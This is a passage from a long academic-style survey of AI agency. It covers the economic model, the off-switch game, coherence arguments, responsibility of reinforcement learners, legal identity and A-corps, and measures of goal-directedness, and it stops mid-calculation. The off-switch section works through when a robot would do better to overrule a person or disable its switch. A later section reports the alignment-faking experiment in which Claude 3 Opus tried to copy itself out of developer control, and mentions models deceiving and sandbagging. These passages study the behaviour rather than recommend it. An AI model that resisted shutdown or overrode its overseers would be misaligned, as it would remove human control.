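Psychologists have studied when people attribute moral agency to machines. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies. Researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency and have seldom used it, so the review also relies on indirect signs, such as whether people blame a machine.

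Human-like behaviour in a machine can lead people to see it as a moral agent. This perception may also depend on the machine's appearance, how researchers present it, the observer's age and culture, and whether the setting is military or otherwise high-stakes. Tok and colleagues conclude that people attribute a "partial" or "incomplete" moral agency to machines.

Blame is an imperfect sign that people perceive moral agency. Someone who says that a robot is to blame for an accident may only mean that it caused the accident, in the way that people blame the weather. Even a perfect measure of what people perceive wouldn't show that they were right. Suppose a manufacturer gives the fine-sensitive sales agent a warm human voice and the harm-sensitive one only plain text. Buyers might see more moral agency in the agent with the voice, although the voice has no effect on what either agent can recognise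 or act on. If an older buyer and a younger one disagreed about the same program, their ages might explain the disagreement without showing which of them was right.

People correct these attributions when they learn more, which counts against a relational theorist who answers that the attributions are all there is to agency. For example, someone who thinks a sales agent chose to mention a fault may change their mind on learning that a crash triggered the message automatically. The studies still help lawmakers predict whether an injured buyer will blame the program or the company that sold it.

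## The economic model in the design of AI, 1995 to 2026

Computer science students usually learn a definition of an agent that comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. The definition adopts much of the economic model of agency and draws little on the philosophers' debate. Engineers have since used that model to design machines and to describe the people those machines should help.

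### The rational agent

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig distinguished four kinds of system that AI researchers might be trying to build: those that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. They chose the last. As Peris and Scantamburlo (2025) explain in *Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education*, the textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A rational agent picks the action that it expects to score best on a performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far. This definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter or a thermostat.

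Peris and Scantamburlo trace this idea of rationality to von Neumann and Morgenstern, with the performance measure replacing utility. Economists observe choices and look for a utility function that fits them, but engineers write the function first and then build a machine whose choices score well on it. Somebody at a company therefore has to decide what a sales agent will prefer, whereas Becker could take an offender's preferences as given.

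In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one and adjusts itself to collect more. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, a whole course of events is worth

U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T).

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and Jahn 2024) calls this "implemented instrumental rationality", because the program learns efficient means to whatever ends the rewards encode.

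Engineers can try to add morality in the same way. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes the simplest method, in which the user specifies moral good and evil as further goals and adds them to the reward. For example, an engineer might turn the fine-sensitive sales agent into something like the harm-sensitive one by subtracting 150 points for each injured buyer. The program would count as a moral agent under Floridi and Sanders's definition even without this change, because it can already cause good or evil.

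### King Midas and the standard model

Russell later came to think this way of building machines was fundamentally flawed. In what he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine optimises it, but people can rarely state exactly what they want. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning about machines in 1960. If a manufacturer rewards a sales agent for every fault it mentions, the agent may list so many scratches and loose screws that the buyer overlooks a dangerous fault.

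Russell's alternative is a machine built on three principles, which *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell and Norvig revised their textbook for its fourth edition to reflect this approach.

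The third principle brings in the economic model a second time, now as a description of people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches what somebody does and looks for a reward function that would explain it, much as Samuelson's economist inferred preferences from purchases. Since people make mistakes, the program has to allow for some noise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain the usual assumption, which is that the probability of choosing an option c rises with its expected utility:

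P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c)).

The number β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. If one of two answers is better by one unit of utility, a person with a β of 0 picks it half the time, with a β of 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and with a β of 3 about 95 per cent of the time. Companies rely on a similar assumption when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers fit a reward function to those choices, then train the model to score well on it.

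### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether making the machine uncertain about its objective would remove this reason.

In the off-switch game, a robot aims to maximise a person's utility and is considering an act. The person knows what the act is worth to her, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, proposing the act and letting her decide.

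Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 with a chance of 0.6 and −10 with a chance of 0.4. Acting at once yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

on average. If the robot defers, the person allows the act when it is worth 10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. Deferring therefore yields

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,

so the robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the person chooses rationally. If U is the value of the act, deferring yields the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot would get by acting at once or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad, because the robot learns something about U from the person's decision. If she pressed the switch at random four times in ten, deferring would yield only 0.6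 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

Real people are neither random nor perfectly rational. Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the act is worth. Deferring then yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. With equal stakes on both sides, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If it is 95 per cent sure that the act is good, it should overrule someone who errs one time in ten. Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same arithmetic applies to a robot whose confidence is misplaced.

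Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives other reasons why a machine might not defer. In one example, a program is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice and considers every value of the booking to her between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. The gain from asking is so small that if a bad phone line makes the program confuse "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better not to ask. Some sensible decision rules also give an agent less reason to learn. For example, an agent that gives special weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it could be misleading.

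Even when the robot defers, it does so because the person's decision improves the expected payoff, and the game does not represent her right to decide. It also matters whose utility the robot maximises. Suppose a sales agent maximises its manager's utility, and the manager knowingly wants to hide the fault. Asking the manager first would only make the agent more certain that it should stay silent.

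### How should a machine understand the people it helps?

Sparks and Wright agree with Russell that machines should learn people's objectives, but they question his economic model of people, which uses structural rationality as its standard. They compare it with a model inspired by Aristotle, in which rationality is substantive and includes having good ends.

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends, since a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Russell takes this to support the economic view. Sparks and Wright think Aristotle meant that people work out what would count as achieving an end, as a geometer looks for a legitimate way to construct a square inside a circle. An orator who wins over an audience with lies hasn't achieved the orator's true end, which is good persuasion. Deliberating well also takes good character. A callous person may not notice that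 somebody is grieving, and if they do notice, will probably comfort them clumsily.

Sparks and Wright's first case is Ebenezer, who is obsessed with money and neglects everything else, but is perfectly consistent about it. An assistant built on the economic model would check that he isn't mistaken about what he wants and then help him get richer. An Aristotelian assistant would take his true objective to be having the right amount of money and handling it well, as part of a good life. They admit that it is odd to attribute to Ebenezer an end he plainly rejects, but reply that interpreting his objectives and assisting him are separate tasks. He may have complete authority over what a machine takes his objectives to be but not over what it helps him do.

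Sherlock is the unwilling addict, who judges that he should stop taking a drug but voluntarily keeps taking it. The economic model doesn't favour his judgment over his craving, so the economic assistant might conclude that he prefers the drug and help him come to terms with that. The Aristotelian assistant treats his judgment as his objective and his drug use as weakness of will, so it helps him quit. This case is stronger than Ebenezer's because the assistant takes Sherlock at his word.

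Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates parting with the money. On the economic model, little is wrong, since he does what he prefers. On the Aristotelian view, he isn't fully rational until his feelings match his judgment, so an assistant might help him enjoy giving. This is the least persuasive of the cases. A follower of Kant might think Carnegie's motive is already admirable and his feelings are his own business.

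Emma thinks of herself as a good person but rarely reflects on what that means. She gives money to someone in need one day and ignores a similar person the next. The economic assistant would encourage her to reflect so that she finds out what she really prefers, and the Aristotelian one so that she learns what is worth doing and why. If Emma reflected and settled on being consistently selfish, only the economic assistant would have finished its work.

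An assistant that corrects people's ends could take control away from them. Sparks and Wright answer that only humans can have human virtues, and that feelings such as compassion are the main evidence about what is good for people. A machine would therefore have to keep learning from humans, including those who often act foolishly.

Sparks and Wright accept that this doesn't fully answer the charge of paternalism. Ebenezer may have a right to be wrong about his own life, and citizens of a free society reasonably disagree about what a good life is. They suggest that a thinner standard, such as John Stuart Mill's, may be enough, with a machine deferring to people except when their choices would harm others. This standard is easier to defend, but it would let Ebenezer go on hoarding, and so it gives up much of what made the Aristotelian assistant distinctive.

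The Aristotelian assistant would also be harder to build in practice. The economic assistant needs only to observe choices, while the Aristotelian one also needs information about how the things people choose contribute to a good life, and nobody has yet developed the formal tools for this. Sparks and Wright conclude that designers should respect the aspects of agency that the economic model risks leaving out, though they don't claim that their own model is better overall.

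### Should a machine judge ends for itself?

A machine can model people in one way and reason about its own conduct in another. An assistant might understand Ebenezer in Aristotle's terms and still choose every reply by maximising a reward that a company had set. Conversely, a machine that could question its own ends might use the economic model to predict what customers will buy.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that machines should respond to reasons for adopting one end over another. They welcome Russell's proposal because his machine at least tries to find out what its ends should be. But it relies only on what people want, and Russell recognises that people sometimes want bad things. Wright and Sparks add that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent. That depends partly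 on how intelligence is defined, and their objection about bad wants is stronger.

They also think their approach explains why a machine should be uncertain, since anyone who reflects on what is good has grounds for doubt. But the arithmetic of the off-switch game then applies to moral judgments too. A sales agent that was nearly certain that hiding a dangerous fault is wrong would overrule a manager who ordered it to keep quiet. Many people would welcome that, but an agent that was equally certain and mistaken would also overrule the manager.

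Baum and colleagues propose a more limited approach, which they illustrate with a reinforcement learner near a bridge, where somebody may be drowning or crossing in the agent's way. The agent learns from feedback which of these facts are reasons for which actions, and the system blocks any action that those reasons don't justify. The designers only have to settle what an agent could justify, not what is morally right. The agent responds to reasons, but it still depends on its teachers to give it valid ones and doesn't judge for itself which considerations should count.

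### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the economic model both as a description of people and as a standard for machines. They also reject the aim that usually goes with it, which is to make an AI system satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

They mainly object that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking doesn't record the reasons. An assistant that knows only that a buyer chose machine A over machine B can't tell whether to recommend machine C, which is quieter than A but less safe. People may also have no ranking at all. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and comfort under a dictatorship may find neither better, without finding them equally good.

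Reward functions have a further limit, because they score each step by the situation at that moment. If a sales agent promises on Monday to send an inspection report on Friday, and Friday's situation includes no record of the promise, the reward function gives the same score to keeping the promise as to sending a report nobody requested. Engineers can add the promise to the description of the situation, but they have to foresee that it will matter.

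Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult. Someone who always picks apples may like apples and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible. Both hypotheses fit everything an observer sees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A program could then treat a hurried choice as weaker evidence than a considered one.

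The economic model also creates a problem for assistants that handle many kinds of request. An assistant rewarded for satisfying whatever the user asks has an incentive to steer the user towards easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. A good standard for selling machinery would presumably require a warning about dangerous faults, whatever the manager preferred. Such a standard would protect buyers better than the manager's preferences do. But much of the dispute would then be about who negotiates the standards, and a program could follow a role's rules without understanding their purpose.

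In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick" models of value to replace bare preference rankings. When somebody spends hours scrolling through social media, a preference model records that they chose to, but not whether the choice reflects a value, an addiction or pressure from friends. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices, but they need a view of what is good for people to decide which choices are distorted. A thick model would also represent why somebody values something, for example that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. This should help a machine apply the value in situations that nobody anticipated.

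Some companies already write values down in plain language and train models to follow them. Edelman and colleagues think such texts have too little structure to guide reasoning reliably, but they acknowledge that their alternative, thick models of value, is still mostly theoretical. Their criticism of preferences, which draws on Sen's, is more developed than this alternative.

### Must a capable system maximise expected utility?

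Designers couldn't act on much of this criticism if every highly capable system were bound to become an expected-utility maximiser. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, argued along these lines by extending the money pump. If an agent's preferences violate the expected-utility axioms, somebody can offer it a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. They reasoned that capable systems will avoid such losses and so will come to satisfy the axioms.

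Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that none of the theorems cited for this argument establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, and it doesn't mention exploitation. Deriving a prediction about AI from the theorem requires a money-pump argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

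Suppose an agent prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its lost wedding album to the other. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If the dollar makes no difference, the agent has what philosophers call a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. If the agent makes both swaps, it ends up a dollar worse off than if it had made neither.

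Thornley points out that the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has refused the egg with the dollar, it won't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming, this policy never makes it act against those preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed money-pump arguments for the other axioms, but they assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent.

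Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the argument for completeness works as a prediction of behaviour, but thinks the wider argument fails elsewhere. Nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny, which may be eccentric but isn't a certain loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible money pump. Perfect consistency takes a lot of computation that a developer could put to better use. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet companies survive. People who want to take advantage of others usually lie to them or threaten them, and coherent preferences don't protect against either.

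Finally, the old objection that the model is trivial applies to machines too, because some utility function fits the behavior of even a robot that only twitches. An observer can't predict what a system will do without knowing what kind of goals it has.

Coherence arguments therefore don't show that capable systems must maximise expected utility, but they do support a weaker claim. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that systems will face some pressure towards coherence, and Bales accepts that they may come closer to it where exploitation is a real risk. Reinforcement learning adds to the pressure because, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, it encodes an objective explicitly. But developers can also train against it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) argues that a system has no incentive to drop its absolute rules for the sake of coherence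 if its reward depends on more than the value of outcomes, as when it is trained never to break certain rules.

Research on language models gives the weaker claim some support. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports less coherence in a test that varies the details of the options step by step and checks whether a model's preferences change sensibly. The smallest model scored 58.2 per cent with reasoning switched on, while two larger models without reasoning scored 54.1 and 41.3 per cent. Coherence may thus depend more on whether a model deliberates than on its size, which is another reason for caution about tests that switch reasoning off, such as Wasson and colleagues'.

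### Goals that come from somebody else

A person has usually helped choose a machine's preferences, whether or not they are coherent. Peris and Scantamburlo think this makes machines fundamentally different from human beings. They contrast the rational agent with a "volitional" account of agency that goes back to Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. On this account, people have original purposes of their own, whereas AI systems derive their purposes from someone else, as an arrow gets its direction from an archer.

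People can judge the quality of their motives as well as the efficiency of their means. Someone may jump into the sea to save a drowning child, even with a tiny chance of success, because they think it is right to try. An economist could assign a utility to trying, but Peris and Scantamburlo are interested in the rescuer's ability to ask whether an aim is worth having. They offer the account to help engineers understand human oversight, and they don't propose building machines to fit it.

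The comparison with an arrow makes the difference look more obvious than it is, because an arrow can't revise its route, let alone reconsider its target. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada (2026) gives a more exact argument that doesn't assume human purposes are original.

A reinforcement learner whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes may end up with grapes by accident, or because it hasn't learned where the cheese is. But if it can predict the results of its actions and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. Experience can change its estimate of which actions bring reward, but can't make it value grapes more than cheese, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns.

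In the moral version of this example, harming people replaces the cheese and helping them replaces the grapes. The agent can't knowingly and competently do good, and it can't learn better aims. Sripada concludes that it isn't morally responsible for the harm it does, and calls this view "RL incompatibilism". Unlike older arguments against responsibility, the argument doesn't rely on determinism, or on the claim that people must be responsible for their own preferences before they can be responsible for acting on them.

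Sripada considers several ways to build an agent whose basic aims are not fixed. Placing the agent in a larger, more complicated world doesn't change its basic aims, and adding randomness only makes it harder to predict. Engineers could add a higher-order reward function that selects among lower ones, but that function would itself be fixed. They could also give the agent an open-ended goal, such as doing whatever morality requires, and let it work out the details. An agent with that goal might reason its way to a rule against deceit, but the same reasoning would not persuade an agent that started with the goal of doing whatever its selfish interests require.

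A last suggestion is that agents with different initial rewards might converge on the right aims, just as two people with different initial beliefs can come to agree if they see enough evidence. Sripada replies that beliefs correspond to the part of a reinforcement learner that changes with experience, while the reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy, which evidence doesn't alter.

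This argument conflicts with Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. They held that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. But if the fine-sensitive sales agent's reward function counts only money, danger to a buyer could never by itself change what the agent does. If Sripada is right, the fact that it reacts to fines is not evidence that it could have acted on the danger.

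The argument is less secure for real machines because it treats the reward function as the agent's own aims. In many systems, that function scores behaviour during training and isn't part of the finished program. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers use "reward" sometimes for a learning signal and sometimes for what an agent finds desirable. A sales agent rewarded for pleasing customers might end up pursuing their approval, their safety or both. To apply Sripada's argument to such an agent, an investigator would first have to find out what it pursues after training and whether reasons can change that.

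The most obvious reply is that human ends have outside sources too, and Sripada accepts this. Somebody has to specify a machine's reward function, and biology may specify a person's. In one of Sripada's examples, biology gives a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team, a liking for companionship and athletic skill. Those likings become attached to the team in the company of the fan's father and friends. If people are reinforcement learners of this kind, which Sripada regards as plausible but unproven, they aren't truly responsible either.

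So the argument can't show on its own that machines are less responsible than people. Someone who is sure that people are sometimes responsible could conclude that people aren't reinforcement learners, in which case humans and machines would differ in design. Or that person could reject the assumption that responsible agents must be able to change their most basic aims. Frankfurt would reject it, since he thought the willing addict could be responsible without being able to do otherwise.

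Some philosophers look for the difference in who supplied the goals. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys views on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. A company chooses a sales agent's goals for its own purposes, whereas evolution has no purposes. But parents and teachers also set out to shape what children care about, and few people think this excuses those children once they grow up. The view also has odd results for machines. Suppose a company deliberately trains one sales agent to care only about money, and an engineer's typing error produces an exact copy. The copy isn't carrying out anybody's plan, so on this view it may be more responsible than the original, even though both recognise the same reasons and would treat every buyer the same way.

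## Do incentives make AI systems agents? Proposals and tests, 2009 to 2026

A legislature that wants AI sales agents to disclose dangerous faults mainly needs to know whether a penalty would change what they do. It has little reason to care whether a company chose their goals or a typing error produced them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law should treat AI systems as agents on roughly this basis. They count any system, or collection of systems, as an agent if it acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. It need not be conscious, and when they write that an AI system "wants" something, they mean only that it behaves as if it does.

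Their main argument is that goal-directed systems already adjust to whatever hinders their goals. An AI agent that finds its hardware too slow for a task moves the work to the cloud, and it would adjust to a fine for hiding a fault in the same way. The fine affects what the agent does as long as it would hinder the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while working, even if the agent doesn't respect the law and never came across fines in training. A fine therefore makes a particular way of pursuing a goal less worthwhile, without changing the goal itself as the rewards developers use in training can.

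Arbel and colleagues add that even the bacterium *E. coli* steers towards nutrients and away from toxins, and that the dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards tomato plants in preference to wheat. These examples suggest that responding to incentives is ordinary and takes little sophistication. But a language-model agent can read the law, estimate the likely penalty for a violation and change its plans before anyone has punished it. The case for using legal penalties as a deterrent depends on this foresight, which bacteria and vines lack.

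### Which AI did it?

Penalties have to reach the right target, which is harder with software than with people. In an example that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small programs to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents explain that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The small programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of the assistant that approved the connection.

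Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two ways of identifying AI systems. Thin identity connects each action to a responsible human, much as banks must know who owns an account. Thick identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit whose goals led to the harm.

Some legal scholars think the law only has to divide rights and duties among human beings, and thin identity would be enough for that. Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. The company may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, while the employee could have refrained from killing. An AI agent's user can be in the company's position, because the agent's goals depend on its training data, the developer's rewards, the provider's standing instructions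 and the user's own request, and no single person controls all of these.

To explain why thick identity has to follow goals, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law then has to punish both twins to deter either.

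Copies of a language model raise the same problem. If every copy has the goal that users get help, shutting down one conversation barely affects that goal, because the other copies keep helping. If each copy has the goal of being the one that helps, the copies may compete. Their instructions may also make them diverge. If one copy has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book a flight to Copenhagen for the same trip, an observer can't easily tell whether they will cooperate.

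### Companies run by software

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners, which would establish thin identity. Arbel and colleagues don't expect officials to work out which systems share goals.

An AI manager would hold a secret digital key to act for the A-corp, and could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid key or permission would legally be the A-corp's act. The manager couldn't escape a penalty by blaming another system, so it would have a strong reason to be careful about which systems it trusted.

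Thick identity is supposed to emerge because an AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. A manager that gives broad powers to a system with different goals may lose both. Careful managers will therefore share control only with systems whose goals match their own, and A-corps with careless managers will run out of money. The surviving A-corps should act as coherent agents, even though nobody has looked inside them to find out what they pursue.

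The first part of this argument is more convincing than the second. A court that confiscates an A-corp's money makes its goals harder to achieve. But an A-corp may survive competition despite a good deal of incoherence. Bales noted, in discussing money pumps, that human companies survive even though their boards can have circular preferences.

The penalty also can't exceed what the A-corp owns. Suppose the fine-sensitive sales agent runs an A-corp that will have 500 after selling the machine, including the 100 it gains by hiding the fault. A fine of 1,000 can then take only 500. If p is the chance of detection, Becker's formula for the value of silence becomes

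(1 − p) × 100 + p × (100 − 500) = 100 − 500p.

A company that cannot pay the whole fine profits from staying silent as long as the chance of detection is below 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a company that can. Arbel and colleagues point out that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital. They would also eventually make A-corps compulsory for AI agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot choose a well-funded A-corp.

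A fine also does little to deter a system that can achieve all its goals in a single act, because the system has no use for the money afterward. And the human owner may withdraw the company's profits, leaving the AI manager with nothing to lose to a fine. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let their AI managers use some of the company's assets for the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. That would strengthen the incentive, but it would also fund goals that no human chose.

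### Motive or competence?

A year earlier, Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) had given two reasons to doubt that incentives would work well on AI agents. Bonuses and penalties rely on human self-interest, while robots, as the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey put it, "don't necessarily care about money". Developers could perhaps build an agent that did care about its own finances, but it would then have a conflict of interest whenever it acted for somebody else, and agency law exists largely to prevent such conflicts.

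Arbel and colleagues make a good case that fines can deter an AI agent that doesn't care about money for its own sake. An agent whose only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked, for example, still needs money to buy goods, so it has a reason to avoid fines. The argument works less well for an agent that will stop running once it has finished one short task.

Kolt's second reason is that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, not motivation. A customer-service agent may give wrong information about a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar. A larger fine will not give the agent the knowledge it lacks. It might lead the agent to check its answer or pass the question to a person, but only if the agent can tell that it lacks that knowledge.

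AI agents have become much more capable since Kolt wrote, so incompetence now explains fewer of their failures on routine tasks, but it still matters whether a particular failure comes from incompetence or incentives. An AI sales agent may fail to mention a fault because it misread the inspection report, or because mentioning it would lose the sale. The buyer gets the same message in both cases, but only in the second would a higher fine directly address the problem.

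### Teams of AI agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the principal-agent model from economics to teams in which one AI system divides up a task and others carry out the parts. The supervising system is the principal. It doesn't have access to all of its sub-agents' information, because each has processed different material and can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. It usually can't see the reasoning behind their reports either.

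Hidden information does no harm as long as the sub-agents report honestly. Rauba and colleagues argue that honesty can no longer be safely assumed, because researchers have caught language models deceiving people and deliberately underperforming in tests. They therefore expect two problems that economists call adverse selection, where a supervisor may not know what kind of sub-agent it is choosing, and moral hazard, where it may be unable to see what the sub-agent does afterwards.

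In their worked example, the owner can't see how hard a human gold miner works. A $100 bonus for a good find leads the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

A miner can spend a $100 bonus, but it is less clear what would serve as a bonus for a program that runs for ten minutes. Some of the economists' remedies don't need one. A supervisor can check a sample of the work, or compare reports from two sub-agents that inspected the same machine. These methods help whether a sub-agent is dishonest or merely careless, so their success wouldn't show that it had motives.

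In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) objects to governing AI systems by threats. A threat to modify or delete a system unless it adopts its designers' values can work only if the system values its own continuation and the designers keep a permanent advantage over it. Even then, it may teach the system to hide its values. Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues on the model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy itself out of its developer's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time when it had information about a new training objective, and 0.5 per cent when it didn't. The prospect of retraining changed the model's behaviour in the opposite direction from what a regulator would want.

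Sekatskaya instead proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract", under which human beings and AI systems cooperate because both benefit. This would give an AI system a reason to be open about its goals. But the contract still relies on incentives, and a system that kept it only for its benefits would have no reason to keep it once they ended. A contract also needs parties that last, and Sekatskaya, who accepts that current models are at most "emergent" agents, expects genuine agents to have continuity over time and a stable personality.

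### The floor of agency

Neither fines nor contracts settle how simple an agent can be. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) looked for the minimum and set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system defines its own boundary with its surroundings, without an observer having to draw one.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
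- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms, so that what it does can go well or badly for it.

Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate individuality with a desk. The table, pen, lamp and computer form a "workplace" only because an observer finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts hold together, but its designer still decides what it is for and what counts as working properly. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Living things avoid this regress because they maintain their own boundaries.

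Asymmetry, the condition that an agent be the source of its actions, is hard to define. The system as a whole has to drive what it does. It doesn't have to supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. A movement can also start inside the body without the system as a whole driving it, as happens with the tremors of Parkinson's disease.

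Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent is an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. Very simple cell-like systems can meet this definition, and an agent needn't be alive. But an ordinary sales agent seems to fail it, because the manufacturer pays for the servers and decides where one program ends and another begins. An A-corp would come closer, since it would have to earn the money for its own computing and protect its keys from outsiders, but its legal boundary would still depend on a public register.

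The definition explains well how agency could have begun in nature. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. It is less clear why every agent should have to follow that path. Under the definition, a program that planned and argued as well as a person would not count as an agent if someone else maintained it. That classification would be of little use to a buyer who had to deal with the program.

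In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learns. In supervised learning, engineers show a program the correct output for each input, as when they train it to label photographs. In reinforcement learning, a program's reward depends on what its outputs bring about. Both kinds of program learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which satisfies the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But Butlin argues that only the reinforcement learner is an agent, because only its learning is sensitive to the value of outputs as means to something else.

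Language models complicate this division because developers first train them to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning. By Butlin's criterion, any case for calling them agents would rest on the later training. Some systems can also compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the results of alternative actions as the essential property of agency. A bacterium probably does not meet this standard, which is close to the foresight that legal deterrence needs.

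### A causal test

Some researchers have tried to measure agency directly from behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. They ask how much more likely the policy would be if somebody had designed it to serve a goal than if somebody had picked it at random:

G = P(policy | designed for some goal) ÷ P(policy | picked at random).

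They tested the idea on 10,000 small artificial problems, each with ten situations and four actions. Half the policies were solutions to the problems and half were random, and a simple classifier learned to tell them apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy let the program stay in the same situation, because goal-directed policies tended to avoid this.

Measures based only on what a system actually does can mistake luck for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as anything designed for the job, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. *Discovering Agents* therefore defines an agent as a system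 that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

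0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

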